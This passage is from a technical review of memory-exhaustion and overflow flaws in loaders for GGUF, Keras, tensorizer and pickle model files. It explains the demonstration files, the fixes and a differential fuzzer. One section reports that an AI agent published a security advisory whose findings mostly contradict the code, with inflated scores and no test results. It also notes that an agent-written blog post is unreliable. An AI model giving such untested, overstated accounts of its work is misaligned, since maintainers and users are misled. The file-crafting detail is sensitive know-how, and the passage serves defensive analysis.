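The reporter's figures are consistent with a function that multiplies by 18 before it divides by 32. If the true size is 2⁵⁹ + 4 bytes, or 576 petabytes, the intermediate product is 32 times as large, 2⁶⁴ + 128. It wraps to 128, and dividing by 32 gives exactly 4. The repaired check in the loader divides first and accepts the tensor because the true size fits in 64 bits. The reporter does not name the build they tested. Build b8146 added overflow checks to the code that creates tensors, which may stop this file. Comparing the true size with the length of the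 file would stop it in any case.

The severity scores for these flaws are hard to compare. The project scored CVE-2025-53630 at 8.9, as a network attack that needs no user action, and CVE-2026-33298 as a local attack that does need it, although both require somebody to load a malicious model file.

### A size too large to allocate

A correctly calculated size can also crash the loader. *llama.cpp / GGML*, a report on Hugging Face, describes a 96-byte file whose header declares one tensor of 500 billion four-byte numbers but which contains no tensor data. The loader requests 2 TB of memory, and the operating system refuses. The next line of code asserts that the request succeeded, so the process aborts. An application can register a function to run when the assertion fails, but the process still aborts afterward, so the application cannot reject the file and continue.

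The reporter found the crash by fuzzing a valid file of about 13 KB, written by one of llama.cpp's example programs. Each of the 500 trials changed between one and six random bytes. The loader handled most of the damaged files as intended. Five hundred trials can be enough to find a crash because changing one of the upper bytes of a dimension produces an impossible size. The reporter then reduced the input to a 96-byte file in which the crash had a single cause.

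The assertion may come from earlier hardening. A commit from about 2024, SemanticDiff's *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows (ggml/709)*, lists "assert mallocs are successful" (`malloc` is the C function that allocates memory). Aborting is better than continuing with a null pointer, but it is a poor way to handle a bad file on a server with other users.

The outcome also depends on the machine. If the operating system grants the memory request, as it might for a declared 20 GB, the loader then compares that size with the bytes left in the file and returns an ordinary error before it has filled much of the new memory. The process aborts only if the operating system refuses the request. Comparing the sizes before allocating memory would give an ordinary error in both cases. A June 2026 proposal for candle, a Rust machine-learning library that also reads GGUF, does this (GitHub,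 2026).

The reporter rates the flaw as medium severity, partly because they believe every application built on llama.cpp loads models this way, through what they call "the real production model-loading path". But they ran the file through `llama-gguf`, an example program that has the loader read the tensor data. The production code, in `llama-model-loader.cpp`, calls the same function with `no_alloc` turned on. For a file with one tensor, the function then requests only enough memory for one record, without counting the 2 TB. The production code later compares each tensor's position and size with the length of the file. If a tensor doesn't fit, the code throws an exception that the application can catch.

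The report is therefore correct about the crash but wrong about which programs it affects. The crash occurs in programs that leave `no_alloc` off, including third-party tools that use the loader directly. A hosting service that loads users' models through llama.cpp's normal interface would reject the 96-byte file.

The same setting limits the harm from CVE-2025-53630 and CVE-2026-27940, since both require the loader to allocate a buffer for the tensor data. The advisory for CVE-2025-53630 lists this condition, and its demonstration also used `llama-gguf`. CVE-2026-33298 is different because the production code also relies on `ggml_nbytes`. If that function returns 4 MiB for an 18-exabyte tensor, a file with 4 MiB of data appears to contain the whole tensor.

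Another malformed file can crash the loader even with `no_alloc` on. The April 2026 source rejects negative dimensions but not zero. It then tests for overflow by dividing the largest signed 64-bit number by the second, third and fourth dimensions in turn, and on Intel and AMD processors an integer division by zero ends the process. The reporter of the 96-byte file says someone else had already published a demonstration of this flaw. The crash is less serious than memory corruption, but for a service that accepts model files from strangers, it matters more than the failed 2 TB request.

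### An advisory written by an agent

On 15 May 2026, Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, audited the GGUF readers and sent its findings to a public security mailing list. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists six findings: one critical, two high and three medium. Most of them are inconsistent with the source code.

The critical finding concerns the alignment, which has no upper limit. To round a position x up to a multiple of n, the loader computes

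(x + n − 1) AND NOT (n − 1)

which clears the lowest bits of the sum. For an alignment of 2³¹, the agent gives the value of NOT (n − 1) on 64-bit systems as 80000000 in hexadecimal, calls this an incorrect mask, and concludes that an attacker can make the loader read from arbitrary places. But the loader stores the alignment as a 64-bit number on those systems, so the value is FFFFFFFF80000000. The rounding works as intended. From position 100 the loader moves to position 2,147,483,648, the next multiple of 2³¹.

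That position is past the end of a small file, but moving there does not read any memory. If the loader then tries to read tensor data, it gets none and returns an error. With an alignment of 2³¹, the addition could overflow on 32-bit systems only if the header were longer than 2 GiB.

A limit on the alignment would still be sensible. The agent missed that the loader also rounds every tensor's size up to a multiple of the alignment. With an alignment of 2³¹, a tensor containing a single number counts as 2 GiB, and a program with `no_alloc` off will request that much memory for it.

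The agent's sample file would not have tested the alignment. It gives the length of the key `general.alignment` as 16, but the key has 17 characters. The loader takes the final "t" as the first byte of the value's type, reads the type as 1,652, and rejects the file. The sample also labels the value as type 6, a floating-point number, instead of type 4, an unsigned integer. If the length were corrected, the loader would abort because it asserts that the alignment is an unsigned integer. This would crash the process regardless of the alignment's size.

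The first of the two high-severity findings is that the loader allows strings of up to 1 GiB and arrays of up to 2³⁰ elements. The agent multiplies these limits to get a theoretical allocation of one exabyte. But the loader checks each string's declared length against the bytes left in the file before reserving any memory, so a 1 GiB string needs a file of at least 1 GiB.

For an array of strings, the loader requires at least eight bytes in the file per element, since every string begins with an eight-byte length. An empty string object typically takes 32 bytes in memory on a 64-bit system, and the loader briefly holds two copies of the array, so the array can take up about eight times as much memory as it does space in the file. Lowering the 1 GiB limits, as the agent recommends, would change little for small files, because the file's length is already the tighter limit.

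The finding would have been fair for the September 2025 version, whose reader resized a string to its declared length without any check. Resizing a C++ string fills the new space with zeros, so the program would have used the memory as well as requesting it. The release notes for b8146 list "prevent string exhaustion" among the changes.

The other high-severity finding concerns llama.cpp's separate GGUF reader in Python. The agent correctly notes that the C++ loader accepts at most four dimensions per tensor, while the Python reader has no limit. It also claims that a file declaring 2³² − 1 dimensions makes the Python reader load about 32 GiB and exhaust the machine's memory.

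The Python reader opens the file as a memory-mapped NumPy array and takes a slice of it for each field. NumPy slices are views, not copies, and stop at the end of the array, so a request for 32 GiB from a file of a few dozen bytes returns only the bytes that remain. The agent's sample file has 20 bytes left, which NumPy cannot divide into eight-byte numbers, so the reader only raises a ValueError.

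*GGUF Python Reader*, another report on Hugging Face, claims that a 44-byte file can make this reader loop endlessly or run out of memory. For an array of numbers, the reader repeats a loop as many times as the declared count. Slices past the end of the file are empty but don't raise an error, so the loop continues and stores another small Python object each time. With a very large 64-bit count, memory would run out long before the loop finished. The claim is plausible, and comparing the count with the number of bytes left in the file, as the C++ loader does, would fix the problem.

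The three medium findings describe problems that the C++ loader already prevents:

- The agent warns about tensor counts between 2⁶³ − 1 and a limit that the loader calculates by dividing the largest memory size by the size of one record. No such counts exist. A record takes at least two bytes, so the limit is never above 2⁶³ − 1.
- It warns that an array type inside an array escapes validation. The loader's code for choosing a type rejects this case explicitly.
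- It warns about division by a block size of zero. The loader checks for zero first and rejects the file. The unsafe division by a tensor dimension, in the same function, does not appear in the advisory.

The agent scored the alignment finding at 9.1 and the other two at 7.5, rating all three as network attacks that need no user action. It reported no test results, and running its own samples would have exposed the wrong key length and the ValueError.

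### Saved conversations

llama.cpp also reads files that it has written itself. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a *KV cache* (short for keys and values), so that it does not have to recompute them. The server can save this cache to a directory and restore it later to resume a conversation. A restored file is untrusted input if anybody else can write to that directory.

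CVE-2026-43629 is a flaw in how llama.cpp restores KV cache state from a file. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore*, the code calculates how many bytes to write by multiplying the declared number of cells by the size of each cell, and does not check the result. The product can overflow, or it can be correct but larger than the cache's buffer. For example, if a cache has room for 4,096 cells of 1,024 bytes, a file with 8,192 such cells leads to a write of 8 MiB into a 4 MiB buffer. A fix needs to check both that the multiplication does not overflow and that the result fits in the buffer. VulnCheck lists damaged model weights and execution of the attacker's code among the possible results.

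The score of 9.2 is high for a flaw that requires write access to a directory on the server. It is based on a network attacker with no privileges, which is realistic only if another service lets outsiders put files in that directory or if several users share it. The listed affected range ends at build b9058, but Tokarev and Itach, who discovered the flaw, found build b9445 still vulnerable on 1 June 2026. They published a patch and advise against restoring saved state from untrusted writers. By 1 June, the developers had fixed a related flaw in the same feature, CVE-2026-43630, which allowed reads outside a buffer.

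### Ollama

Ollama uses llama.cpp to run models but has its own Go code for reading and converting GGUF files. That code contained CVE-2026-7482, a vulnerability that researchers at the security company Cyera named "Bleeding Llama". A declared size that was too large exposed the server's memory to a remote client.

*Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attack in which a client uploads a GGUF file with a tensor whose declared size extends past the end of the file, then asks the server to convert the model to 32-bit numbers. In the paper's example, the tensor declares 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8,192 bytes, but the buffer holds only 256 bytes. The server still converts all 4,096 numbers, so it reads 7,936 bytes of memory past the end of the buffer. These bytes become weights in the new model. The client can then have the server upload that model to a registry the client controls, and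 recover the bytes from the weights.

The neighbouring memory might contain passwords, access keys or other users' conversations. Suiche estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

An AI agent wrote the post for Suiche's blog, and some of its details are unreliable. In its code sketch, the leak comes from leftover data in a newly created buffer, but Go fills new buffers with zeros. A better explanation is a conversion that reads past the end of the source buffer, though this would require C or Go's unsafe pointers, because ordinary Go code panics instead of reading past the end. The example's numbers are also inconsistent, because a 5,248-byte file whose data start at byte 512 would have 4,736 bytes available for the tensor, not 256.

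The post also contrasts Ollama with the C++ loader, which it describes as never vulnerable because every read is limited to the bytes left in the file. The September 2025 version of the loader lacked that limit, but it was still safe from this leak because it treated a read that returned too few bytes as a failure. Ollama's code accepted the short read and continued with the declared size.

*GGUF readString() Integer Overflow*, a report on Hugging Face, claims that a string length of 2⁶³ can make Ollama run out of memory. According to the report, the Go code reads the length as an unsigned 64-bit number but converts it to a signed one when comparing it with the current buffer's size, which makes it negative. The report concludes that Ollama then tries to allocate 2⁶³ bytes. However, the quoted code allocates memory only if the converted length is larger than the buffer, so Ollama would skip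 the allocation. It would then probably panic when it tried to use 2⁶³ bytes of the old buffer, which could interrupt the request but would not exhaust the machine's memory.

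## Keras: a small file that declares petabytes

llama.cpp's C++ loader can reject a false size by comparing it with the number of bytes left in the file. This comparison doesn't work for Keras, a widely used Python library for deep learning. Keras stores weights in HDF5, a general format for scientific data, and a valid HDF5 array can be far larger than the file that contains it.

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with three main parts. `config.json` describes the model's layers, `metadata.json` gives the Keras version and the date, and `model.weights.h5` is an HDF5 file with the weights.

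### Arrays with missing chunks

HDF5 stores the shape and data type of an array, called a *dataset*, separately from its numbers. It can divide the numbers into *chunks*, blocks of equal size that it compresses individually and finds through an index. A chunk normally takes up no space in the file until a program writes to it. If a program reads a chunk that was never written, the HDF5 library supplies a *fill value*, usually zero. A scientist can therefore declare a grid for a whole year of measurements and fill it in gradually. A dataset without chunks can also take up no space before the first write.

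A dataset's stored size is therefore a poor guide to how much memory it needs. The HDF Group's reference page for *H5Dget_storage_size*, the function that returns the stored size, warns programmers not to use it to estimate memory. The function counts chunks at their compressed size and can return zero.

OSV's *GHSA-mgx6-5cf9-rr43* (2026) describes a file whose dataset has 50,000,000 rows and 50,000,000 columns of four-byte numbers:

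50,000,000 × 50,000,000 × 4 = 10¹⁶ bytes = 8.88 PiB

The file is small mainly because almost all of the dataset's chunks are missing. If each chunk held 512 by 512 numbers, or 1 MiB, the dataset would have room for about 9.5 billion chunks, but the demonstration writes a single zero, so only one chunk exists. The advisory attributes the small file to gzip compression, but gzip shrinks data by a factor of about 1,000 at most, which would still leave 10 TB.

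The advisory gives the file's size as 100–400 KB in one place and 31 KB in another. At 100–400 KB, the amplification factor is 25 billion to 100 billion. Zhuxs's *Keras load_model() HDF5 Shape Bomb PoC* later declared the same shape in 885 bytes, a factor of about 11 trillion.

This line of Keras code requests the memory:

`result[key] = value[()]`

Here `value` is a handle to the dataset, and creating it reads only the dataset's description. Indexing it with `[()]` requests the entire contents, so h5py, the Python library that reads HDF5, tries to create an array of the full declared shape.

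These factors are based on requested memory. No ordinary machine can provide 8.88 PiB, so the request fails immediately with a Python memory error. A smaller declaration can do more damage. Zhuxs also made a 1.3 KB file that declares 40 GB. On a Linux server with 64 GB of memory, half of it in use, the operating system may grant the request and then kill the process as the array fills with zeros.

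*Keras .keras sparse HDF5 weight DoS PoC* measured the memory used by a smaller file, which is 13,470 bytes and declares a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, or 268 MB. Keras's memory use rose by about 800 MB, roughly 60,000 times the file's size, before it rejected the file. The increase was three times the declared size, probably because Keras held several copies of the array during conversion.

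### The first repair: KerasFileEditor

CVE-2026-0897 concerns `KerasFileEditor`, a tool for inspecting and editing saved weights. The advisory wrongly calls it Keras's model loader, but most programs load models with the `load_model` function.

HyperPS (2025), who reported the flaw, submitted a patch on 29 November 2025. Before reading a dataset, the patched editor rejects:

- negative dimensions
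- more than 64 dimensions
- dimensions whose product overflows
- a declared size above 1 GiB

The size limit provides most of the protection. HDF5 stores dimensions as unsigned numbers and allows at most 32 of them, so a dataset that the library can open should never fail the first two checks.

*Google Keras 3.13.0 Denial of Service* (Patil, 2026) reports that the Keras team merged the patch on 29 December. The fix appeared in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-0897 Detail* (2026) lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.0 as vulnerable, but 3.13.1 also lacked the fix.

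### The second repair: load_model

The patch changed only the editor, so `load_model` still read datasets without checking their size. This flaw became CVE-2026-12570. Zhuxs reported that in version 3.14.1 the editor rejected the 885-byte file but `load_model` tried to allocate the full array.

An attack on `load_model` needs a slightly more elaborate file than the one in the first advisory. In an older copy of the Keras source code, `load_model` first builds the model from `config.json`, and then each layer reads its own weights. The advisory's file has an empty configuration, so no layer would read the oversized dataset. An attacker has to give the false shape to a weight that a layer will read, as the 13,470-byte file does.

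The older code also catches any Python exception raised while a layer loads its weights, and reports it at the end as an ordinary error. It could therefore handle a refused request for petabytes of memory, but not a forced kill, which is the outcome in OSV's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026). That record lists exit code 137, which usually means the operating system killed the process.

The flaw in the function that most users call should have a higher severity score than the flaw in the editor. Instead, it scored 5.5, as a local attack, while the editor flaw scored 7.1, as a network attack, even though both require somebody to open a malicious file.

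A report on Hugging Face quotes the repaired check from Keras 3.15.0. The loader now rejects a dataset if both of these conditions hold:

declared size > 4 GiB

declared size > 1,000 × stored size

The 8.88 PiB dataset meets both conditions.

The CVE record is inconsistent about which versions contain this repair. Its description lists every version up to and including 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version field, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026) reproduces, lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed. The version field is probably right about 3.15.0, since the code quoted above comes from that version. The AI-generated advice in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026) follows the description and recommends a version newer than 3.15.0.

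Snyk's *keras@3.12.4* also gives 3.15.0 as the first fixed version, but it lists 3.12.4 as vulnerable. Snyk uses a single range for all versions below 3.15.0, so it cannot show a separate fix for the older 3.12 series. Keras's release notes for 3.12.2 list other protections for HDF5 files but no size check, which is consistent with a fix in 3.12.3. Probably, then, 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 are both fixed, and users of 3.13 or 3.14 need to move to 3.15.0. Version 3.15.1 is safe under all of these accounts.

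### What each size check gets wrong

A loader can compare the declared size with several other quantities. Each comparison accepts some dangerous files, and most reject some legitimate ones:

| Rule | Dangerous file it accepts | Legitimate file it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Declared size no larger than stored size | Gigabytes of real zeros, compressed only by the outer ZIP archive | Any dataset that HDF5 has compressed |
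| Declared size at most 1,000 times stored size | 900 GB of zeros that HDF5 has compressed to 1 GB | A matrix of zeros that compresses slightly better than that |
| At most 1 GiB per dataset | A hundred datasets of 1 GiB each | A 2.9 GiB table of word embeddings |
| Same shape as the model's layer expects | A file whose `config.json` declares an equally enormous layer | Almost none, since a wrong shape normally fails later anyway |

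Keras could set a much stricter limit on the ratio of declared to stored size for files it has written itself. In the older source code, it doesn't compress weights in either HDF5 or the ZIP archive, so the two sizes are equal. A limit of 1,000 leaves room for files that other tools have compressed. Zeros that a program has written to the file seldom compress much further than that, so the limit mainly catches chunks that were declared but never written.

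The stored size does not reflect compression by the outer ZIP archive. If an HDF5 file contains 8 GB of zeros written out in full, its ratio of declared to stored size is 1, but the archive may be only about 8 MB. To catch this, the loader would have to compare the declared size with the size of the whole archive.

The 4 GiB threshold leaves a larger gap, because Keras does not calculate the ratio for datasets below it. The report on Hugging Face describes one such dataset, which declares 1,073,741,823 four-byte numbers, four bytes short of the threshold, and contains no stored data. In *Keras Native .keras OOM PoC (CWE-789)*, TheAuroraAi used a 1,598-byte file to trigger a 2 GB allocation in version 3.14.0, and a dataset of that size would still pass. The threshold exempts small weights that compress well, but it gives little protection to a container with 2 GB of memory.

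An absolute budget avoids this problem if the operator can set it to suit the machine. The editor's fixed limit of 1 GiB is too low for some real models. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens with 3,072 four-byte numbers per token takes 2.9 GiB, so HyperPS overstates the patch's compatibility with valid Keras weight files. The budget should also cover the whole file, because the editor keeps every dataset it reads in memory.

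The report on the 13,470-byte file recommends comparing the dataset's shape with the layer's expected shape before reading any numbers. Keras already compares them, but only after creating the array. The earlier comparison works especially well when a developer builds the model in their own code and loads only the weights from elsewhere, because the attacker then cannot control the expected shape.

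With `load_model`, the expected shape comes from the same archive as the weights. An attacker can describe a dense layer with 50,000,000 inputs and 50,000,000 outputs in `config.json`, and the shapes will match. Keras may then run out of memory while building the layer, before it opens the weights file. The best protection is therefore to limit the total size of the model that `config.json` describes, then compare each dataset with its layer. A loader can do both without allocating memory for weights.

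A scanner could inspect the shapes too, but ModelScan 0.8.8, a tool that checks model files for malicious content, reported no issues with the 13,470-byte file. It skipped the weights because they lacked an attribute that it expects in older Keras files.

### Zip bombs in npz files

Keras can also read weights from NumPy's npz archives. These are ZIP archives with one file per array, and each file begins with a header that gives the array's shape and data type.

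A false shape does less harm here than in HDF5. NumPy requests memory for the full array but raises an error when the data run out, usually before it has filled much of that memory. To exhaust memory, an attacker normally has to supply data that unpack to the declared size. DEFLATE can compress data by at most about 1,000 to 1, so a 10 GB array needs a file of about 10 MB.

A ZIP archive as a whole can exceed this limit if several entries point to the same compressed data. Recent versions of Python reject such archives, and safetensors forbids a similar overlap between tensors.

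Every ZIP entry also declares its unpacked size. Python's ZIP reader never returns more data than that, so a program can check the total declared size against a limit before unpacking anything. Checking the compression ratio is less useful for npz files, because a legitimate array of zeros compresses about as well as a ZIP bomb. Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, often start with such arrays.

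### Unchecked lengths in tensorizer

The cloud-computing company CoreWeave developed tensorizer to load models quickly from web servers and cloud storage. Two reports describe attacks on version 2.12.1, whose loader uses lengths from the file without checking their size. Neither attack relies on compression or missing chunks.

According to *Unbounded bytearray(header_len) allocation in tensorizer TensorDeserializer*, the loader reads an eight-byte length for each tensor's header and immediately creates a buffer of that size. The reporter took a valid file of about 256 KB and changed one header length from 74 bytes to 8 GiB. Memory use rose by 8.6 GB, about 33,000 times the size of the file, because Python fills a new buffer of this type with zeros, which takes up real memory. The loader did not detect that the file was too short to fill the buffer, and the load finished after seven seconds.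 With a length of 128 TiB, the load failed with a memory error in 0.03 seconds.

*tensorizer .tensors deserializer* describes the same problem in an earlier step, where the loader reads the file's metadata. A 73-byte file that declares 256 TiB of metadata causes a memory error. The report also covers a size calculation that wraps to a negative number, but this only makes an assertion fail. The reporter looked for memory corruption and found none.

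Both reports recommend comparing each length with the size of the file and setting a maximum. The maximum is necessary when tensorizer reads from a network stream whose total size is unknown. It is also easier to choose than a limit for Keras weights, because a tensor's header contains a short description and rarely exceeds a few kilobytes. The 64 MiB that one reporter suggests is generous, and a limit of 1 MiB would be unlikely to reject a real model.

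## Pickle: comparing implementations to find malformed inputs

A loader for safetensors or GGUF can check every declared size before it builds anything, because the sizes are all in the header. A pickle file has no such header. It is a sequence of instructions, or *opcodes*, many of which can contain a length. Pickle also has no official specification, so a developer has to read or run Python's own deserialisers to find out what a sequence of bytes means.

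### A program of six opcodes

A pickle deserialiser works like a very simple computer. It carries out the opcodes in order, without loops or branches, and keeps unfinished objects on a *stack*, where most opcodes add or remove something at the top. It also has a *memo*, a numbered store for objects that the file needs again later. In version 2 of the format, the list [7] takes nine bytes:

| Bytes | Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards |
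|---|---|---|---|
| `80 02` | PROTO | Gives the format version, 2 | Empty |
| `5D` | EMPTY_LIST | Puts a new list on the stack | [ ] |
| `71 00` | BINPUT | Stores the top object in the memo as number 0 | [ ] |
| `4B 07` | BININT1 | Puts the one-byte integer 7 on the stack | [ ], 7 |
| `61` | APPEND | Removes the 7 and adds it to the list | [7] |
| `2E` | STOP | Ends the program and returns the top object | |

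A later opcode could fetch the list from the memo by its number, so a file needs to describe an object only once, even if the object appears many times. Pickle's stack is an ordinary data structure, separate from the call stack, so the deserialiser does not call itself to read a deeply nested list.

Other opcodes import a Python function or class by name and call it with arguments from the stack, which is how a pickle file can run code. PyTorch checkpoints are ZIP archives that contain a pickle file describing the tensors and separate files holding their values. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded them in `weights_only` mode by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this mode permits only the functions and classes needed for tensors, dictionaries of tensors and some basic types, unless the user allows more. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle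 models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. It also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model that `weights_only` would reject.

### What a restricted pickle can still demand

PyTorch's documentation warns that `weights_only` "does not guard against denial of service attacks" and that memory corruption may still be possible. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a memory corruption flaw. Restricting imports leaves the basic opcodes available, and these can exhaust memory in several ways.

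Declared lengths are the most familiar problem in malformed pickles. The opcode BINBYTES8 is followed by an eight-byte length and then that many bytes of data. Until December 2025, CPython, the standard implementation of Python, allocated a buffer of the declared length before reading the data.

Memo numbers caused a problem only in CPython's C deserialiser, which kept the memo in a continuous array. If a file stored an object under a number beyond the end of the array, the deserialiser enlarged the array to twice that number of slots. One of CPython's tests is now a 29-byte pickle that stores an empty list as number one billion. With eight bytes per slot, the old code would have requested

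2 × 1,000,000,000 × 8 = 16 GB

for an amplification factor of about 550 million. It also wrote a null pointer into every new slot, so it used the memory as well as requesting it.

OSV's *PSF-2018-6* (2018) describes an earlier flaw in the same code, an integer overflow that occurred when the C deserialiser doubled a large memo number. According to the record, the flaw is relevant only to programs that serialise tens or hundreds of gigabytes. This is true of files that Python writes, because Python numbers objects from zero, but an attacker can choose any number. The fix prevented the overflow but still let the input determine the size of the array.

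Repeated references in a small pickle can expand into gigabytes of text if a program writes out the data after loading it. Willmer's *Can Python's pickle module be used safely?* gives an example with ten lists. The first contains the word "lol" ten times, and each of the others contains the previous list ten times. The pickle takes a few hundred bytes, and the loaded lists take less than 2 KB because they hold only 100 references in total. Printing the last list or converting it to JSON, however, writes out 10¹⁰ words, which is 70 GB of text at seven characters per word, including quotation marks and separators. Every length in the file is correct, so size checks during loading will not catch the problem.

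coldwaterq, in *Fickling DoS*, reported that a file of this kind took Fickling, a tool for analysing pickles, a considerable time to process, although pickle itself parsed it fairly quickly. They also reported a similar file to PyTorch as an attack that works in `weights_only` mode. By their account, PyTorch's solution was to warn users.

Pickle data can also be slow to decode, because older versions of the format write integers as decimal text, and the time to convert them grows with the square of the number of digits. In Willmer's measurements, with inputs of up to a megabyte, a decimal integer could take 10,000 times longer to decode than a binary one. Python has since set a default limit of 4,300 digits on decimal conversions.

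A list of permitted functions can contain a dangerous one. OSV's *CVE-2026-33155* (2026) describes a flaw in DeepDiff, a library for comparing Python data. Its restricted deserialiser checked which classes a pickle used but not the arguments it passed to them. The permitted classes included Python's `bytes`, which creates that many zero bytes when given a number, so a 40-byte pickle could force the program to allocate more than 10 GB. Version 8.6.2 fixed the flaw.

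### Reading in chunks

The problem has been on CPython's issue tracker since 26 February 2024 as issue 115952, *pickle.load() out-of-memory with small file* (2024). Storchaka and Smith fixed it 21 months later in *Fix a potential virtual memory allocation denial of service in pickle* (2025).

The new code still accepts any declared length that the machine can represent, but it no longer trusts it. For data longer than 1 MiB, the C deserialiser works as follows:

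1. It allocates 1 MiB and fills it from the input.
2. If the input runs out, it raises an error.
3. Otherwise it doubles the buffer, up to the declared length, and fills the new part.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has all the data.

The buffer is therefore never larger than

max(1 MiB, 2 × bytes received)

apart from temporary copies while it grows. A sender who declares 100 GB and supplies 1 KB now causes an allocation of 1 MiB, and one who wants the program to allocate 10 GB has to send about 5 GB. A file cannot repeat the trick with many false lengths, because loading stops at the first one. In a matching repair for Apple's property-list format, Storchaka (2025), in *Fix a potential denial of service in plistlib*, describes the resulting limit on memory as proportional to the size of the input file.

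Doubling the buffer also prevents attacks that force excessive copying, since enlarging a buffer can mean copying its contents to a new place. If the deserialiser added 1 MiB at a time, a 1 GiB object could require 1 + 2 + … + 1,023 MiB of copying, or about 512 GiB. With doubling, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 MiB, just under 1 GiB. A comment in the C code gives this reduction in copying as the reason for doubling.

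The C deserialiser now puts an object in a dictionary instead of the memo array if the object's number is beyond the end of the array and more than twice the count of objects already in it. The dictionary needs space only for the entries it contains. The array therefore never grows to more than four slots per stored object. The Python deserialiser already used a dictionary, so it did not need this fix.

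CPython's *Pickle Chunked Reading Benchmark* tests both normal and malicious files. For a file that declares 100 MB but contains 1 KB, it reports peak memory use of 1 MB. It estimates that normal files take about 5% longer to read, or 10% to 20% longer if they contain very large objects. That slowdown is modest for a program that reads untrusted files, but it also affects programs that read only trusted ones.

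Python's developers disagreed about whether the change was worthwhile. In aplaikner's forum thread *Request for review of*, one participant doubted that large allocations mattered much, because a program can reserve address space without using physical memory. The objection is reasonable for the byte buffers, which the C deserialiser did not fill in advance, but not for the memo, where it wrote to every slot. Another participant preferred to let applications set a hard limit on how much data unpickling could read. They also noted that when a pickle is already in memory, the deserialiser can compare each stated length with the number of bytes left. That check would be simpler and stricter than reading in chunks, but it does not work for a stream of unknown length.

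CPython (2025) announced the change in the release notes for an alpha version of Python 3.15. The notes confirm that the attack worked even in programs that restricted imports. They list the change under "Library" but similar repairs for property lists and web connections under "Security", possibly because Python's documentation already warns users never to load untrusted pickles. Anyone who runs an older version should check whether it includes the repair.

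PyTorch's `weights_only` mode has its own deserialiser, so CPython's fix does not apply to it. For ZIP checkpoints, PyTorch first copies the pickle file into memory, so a read stops at the end of the data. It also keeps the memo in a dictionary. False lengths and large memo numbers should therefore do little harm, but attacks that use repeated references still work.

### PickleFuzzer

Memo numbers were dangerous in one of CPython's deserialisers and harmless in the other. *Differential fuzzing* looks for such differences automatically by running several implementations on the same generated input and comparing the results. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, used it on the three implementations in CPython 3.13.0:

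- `pickle`, the deserialiser written in Python
- `_pickle`, the faster C version that Python normally uses
- `pickletools`, a disassembler that lists a file's opcodes without carrying them out

PickleFuzzer builds its inputs from a grammar, because changing random bytes would produce many files that every implementation rejects immediately. Applegate and Kellas worked out the grammar by studying the source code. They sorted the opcodes by the arguments they take: none, a fixed number of bytes, a length followed by that many bytes, or text that ends at a delimiter such as a line break. The fuzzer picks up to 20 random opcodes, gives each one a valid random argument, and adds STOP. It also varies two deserialisation settings: the text encoding and a list of data buffers supplied separately from the file.

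Imports in a random pickle could change the test environment, so PickleFuzzer replaces each one with a function that does nothing, an empty class or an instance of that class. It chooses among them by hashing the requested name, so both deserialisers always receive the same substitute.

An *error discrepancy* occurs when one implementation raises an error and another does not. PickleFuzzer ignores the type of error because CPython's implementations often raise different types for the same problem. A *storage discrepancy* occurs when the two deserialisers finish with different contents in the stack or memo. To detect these, Applegate and Kellas modified both deserialisers to return their internal contents. PickleFuzzer converts the contents to text, removes memory addresses and compares the results. `pickletools` is left out of this comparison because it is a disassembler and builds no objects.

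The first campaign ran for a week and produced over 42 million inputs with error discrepancies and 1,500 with storage discrepancies. Only 13 of the discrepancies were distinct, and PickleFuzzer found all of them within six minutes. A second, 12-hour campaign allowed much larger numbers and byte strings of up to 6 GB, and found one more within ten minutes.

The 14 discrepancies fall into four groups by cause:

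| Cause | Found | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers and text | 5 | 3 | `_pickle` sometimes reads an integer as True or False |
| Types of argument an opcode accepts | 4 | 0 | `_pickle` requires a tuple where the others accept any sequence |
| Rules for the stack and memo | 4 | 3 | `pickletools` rejects a file that leaves extra objects on the stack |
| Length of a frame, a block of opcodes | 1 | 0 | `_pickle` requires the full declared length, while the others accept less |

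The C version differed from the other two in nine cases, `pickletools` in four and the Python version in one. Applegate and Kellas list eight cases without a fix, five of which were still open issues. The maintainers considered some of the extra checks not worth adding. It was also often unclear which implementation was wrong, because there was no specification.

Storchaka and Smith's change may have already resolved part of the frame discrepancy. It made the Python deserialiser reject any frame shorter than its declared length, as the C version does.

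To judge how well the fuzzer worked, Applegate and Kellas had an experienced researcher search the same code by hand for about 60 hours. The researcher also found 14 discrepancies, ten of which matched the fuzzer's. Comparing the fuzzer's ten minutes with those 60 hours overstates its speed advantage, because the ten minutes exclude the time needed to study the opcodes, write the tool and sort the results. However, much of that work can be reused for the next version of Python.

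The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many discrepancies remain. If the two searches had been independent, the expected total would be 14 × 14 ÷ 10, or about 20, and 18 are now known. The true total is probably higher, because the same discrepancies are easy for both methods to find. The inputs that revealed PickleFuzzer's 14 discrepancies contained only one to five opcodes, and Applegate and Kellas acknowledge that the fuzzer may be finding shallow bugs and then making no progress.

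Two of the four discrepancies that PickleFuzzer missed involve very large integers. The other two depend on an exact relationship between a frame's length and the size of the file. Applegate and Kellas estimate the chance of generating this relationship at about 1 in 256, but the real chance must be far smaller, because PickleFuzzer ran for a week and saved over 42 million inputs without finding either discrepancy. This may be because a frame's length is an eight-byte number, and random eight-byte numbers are almost always enormous.

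### When a scanner and a loader disagree

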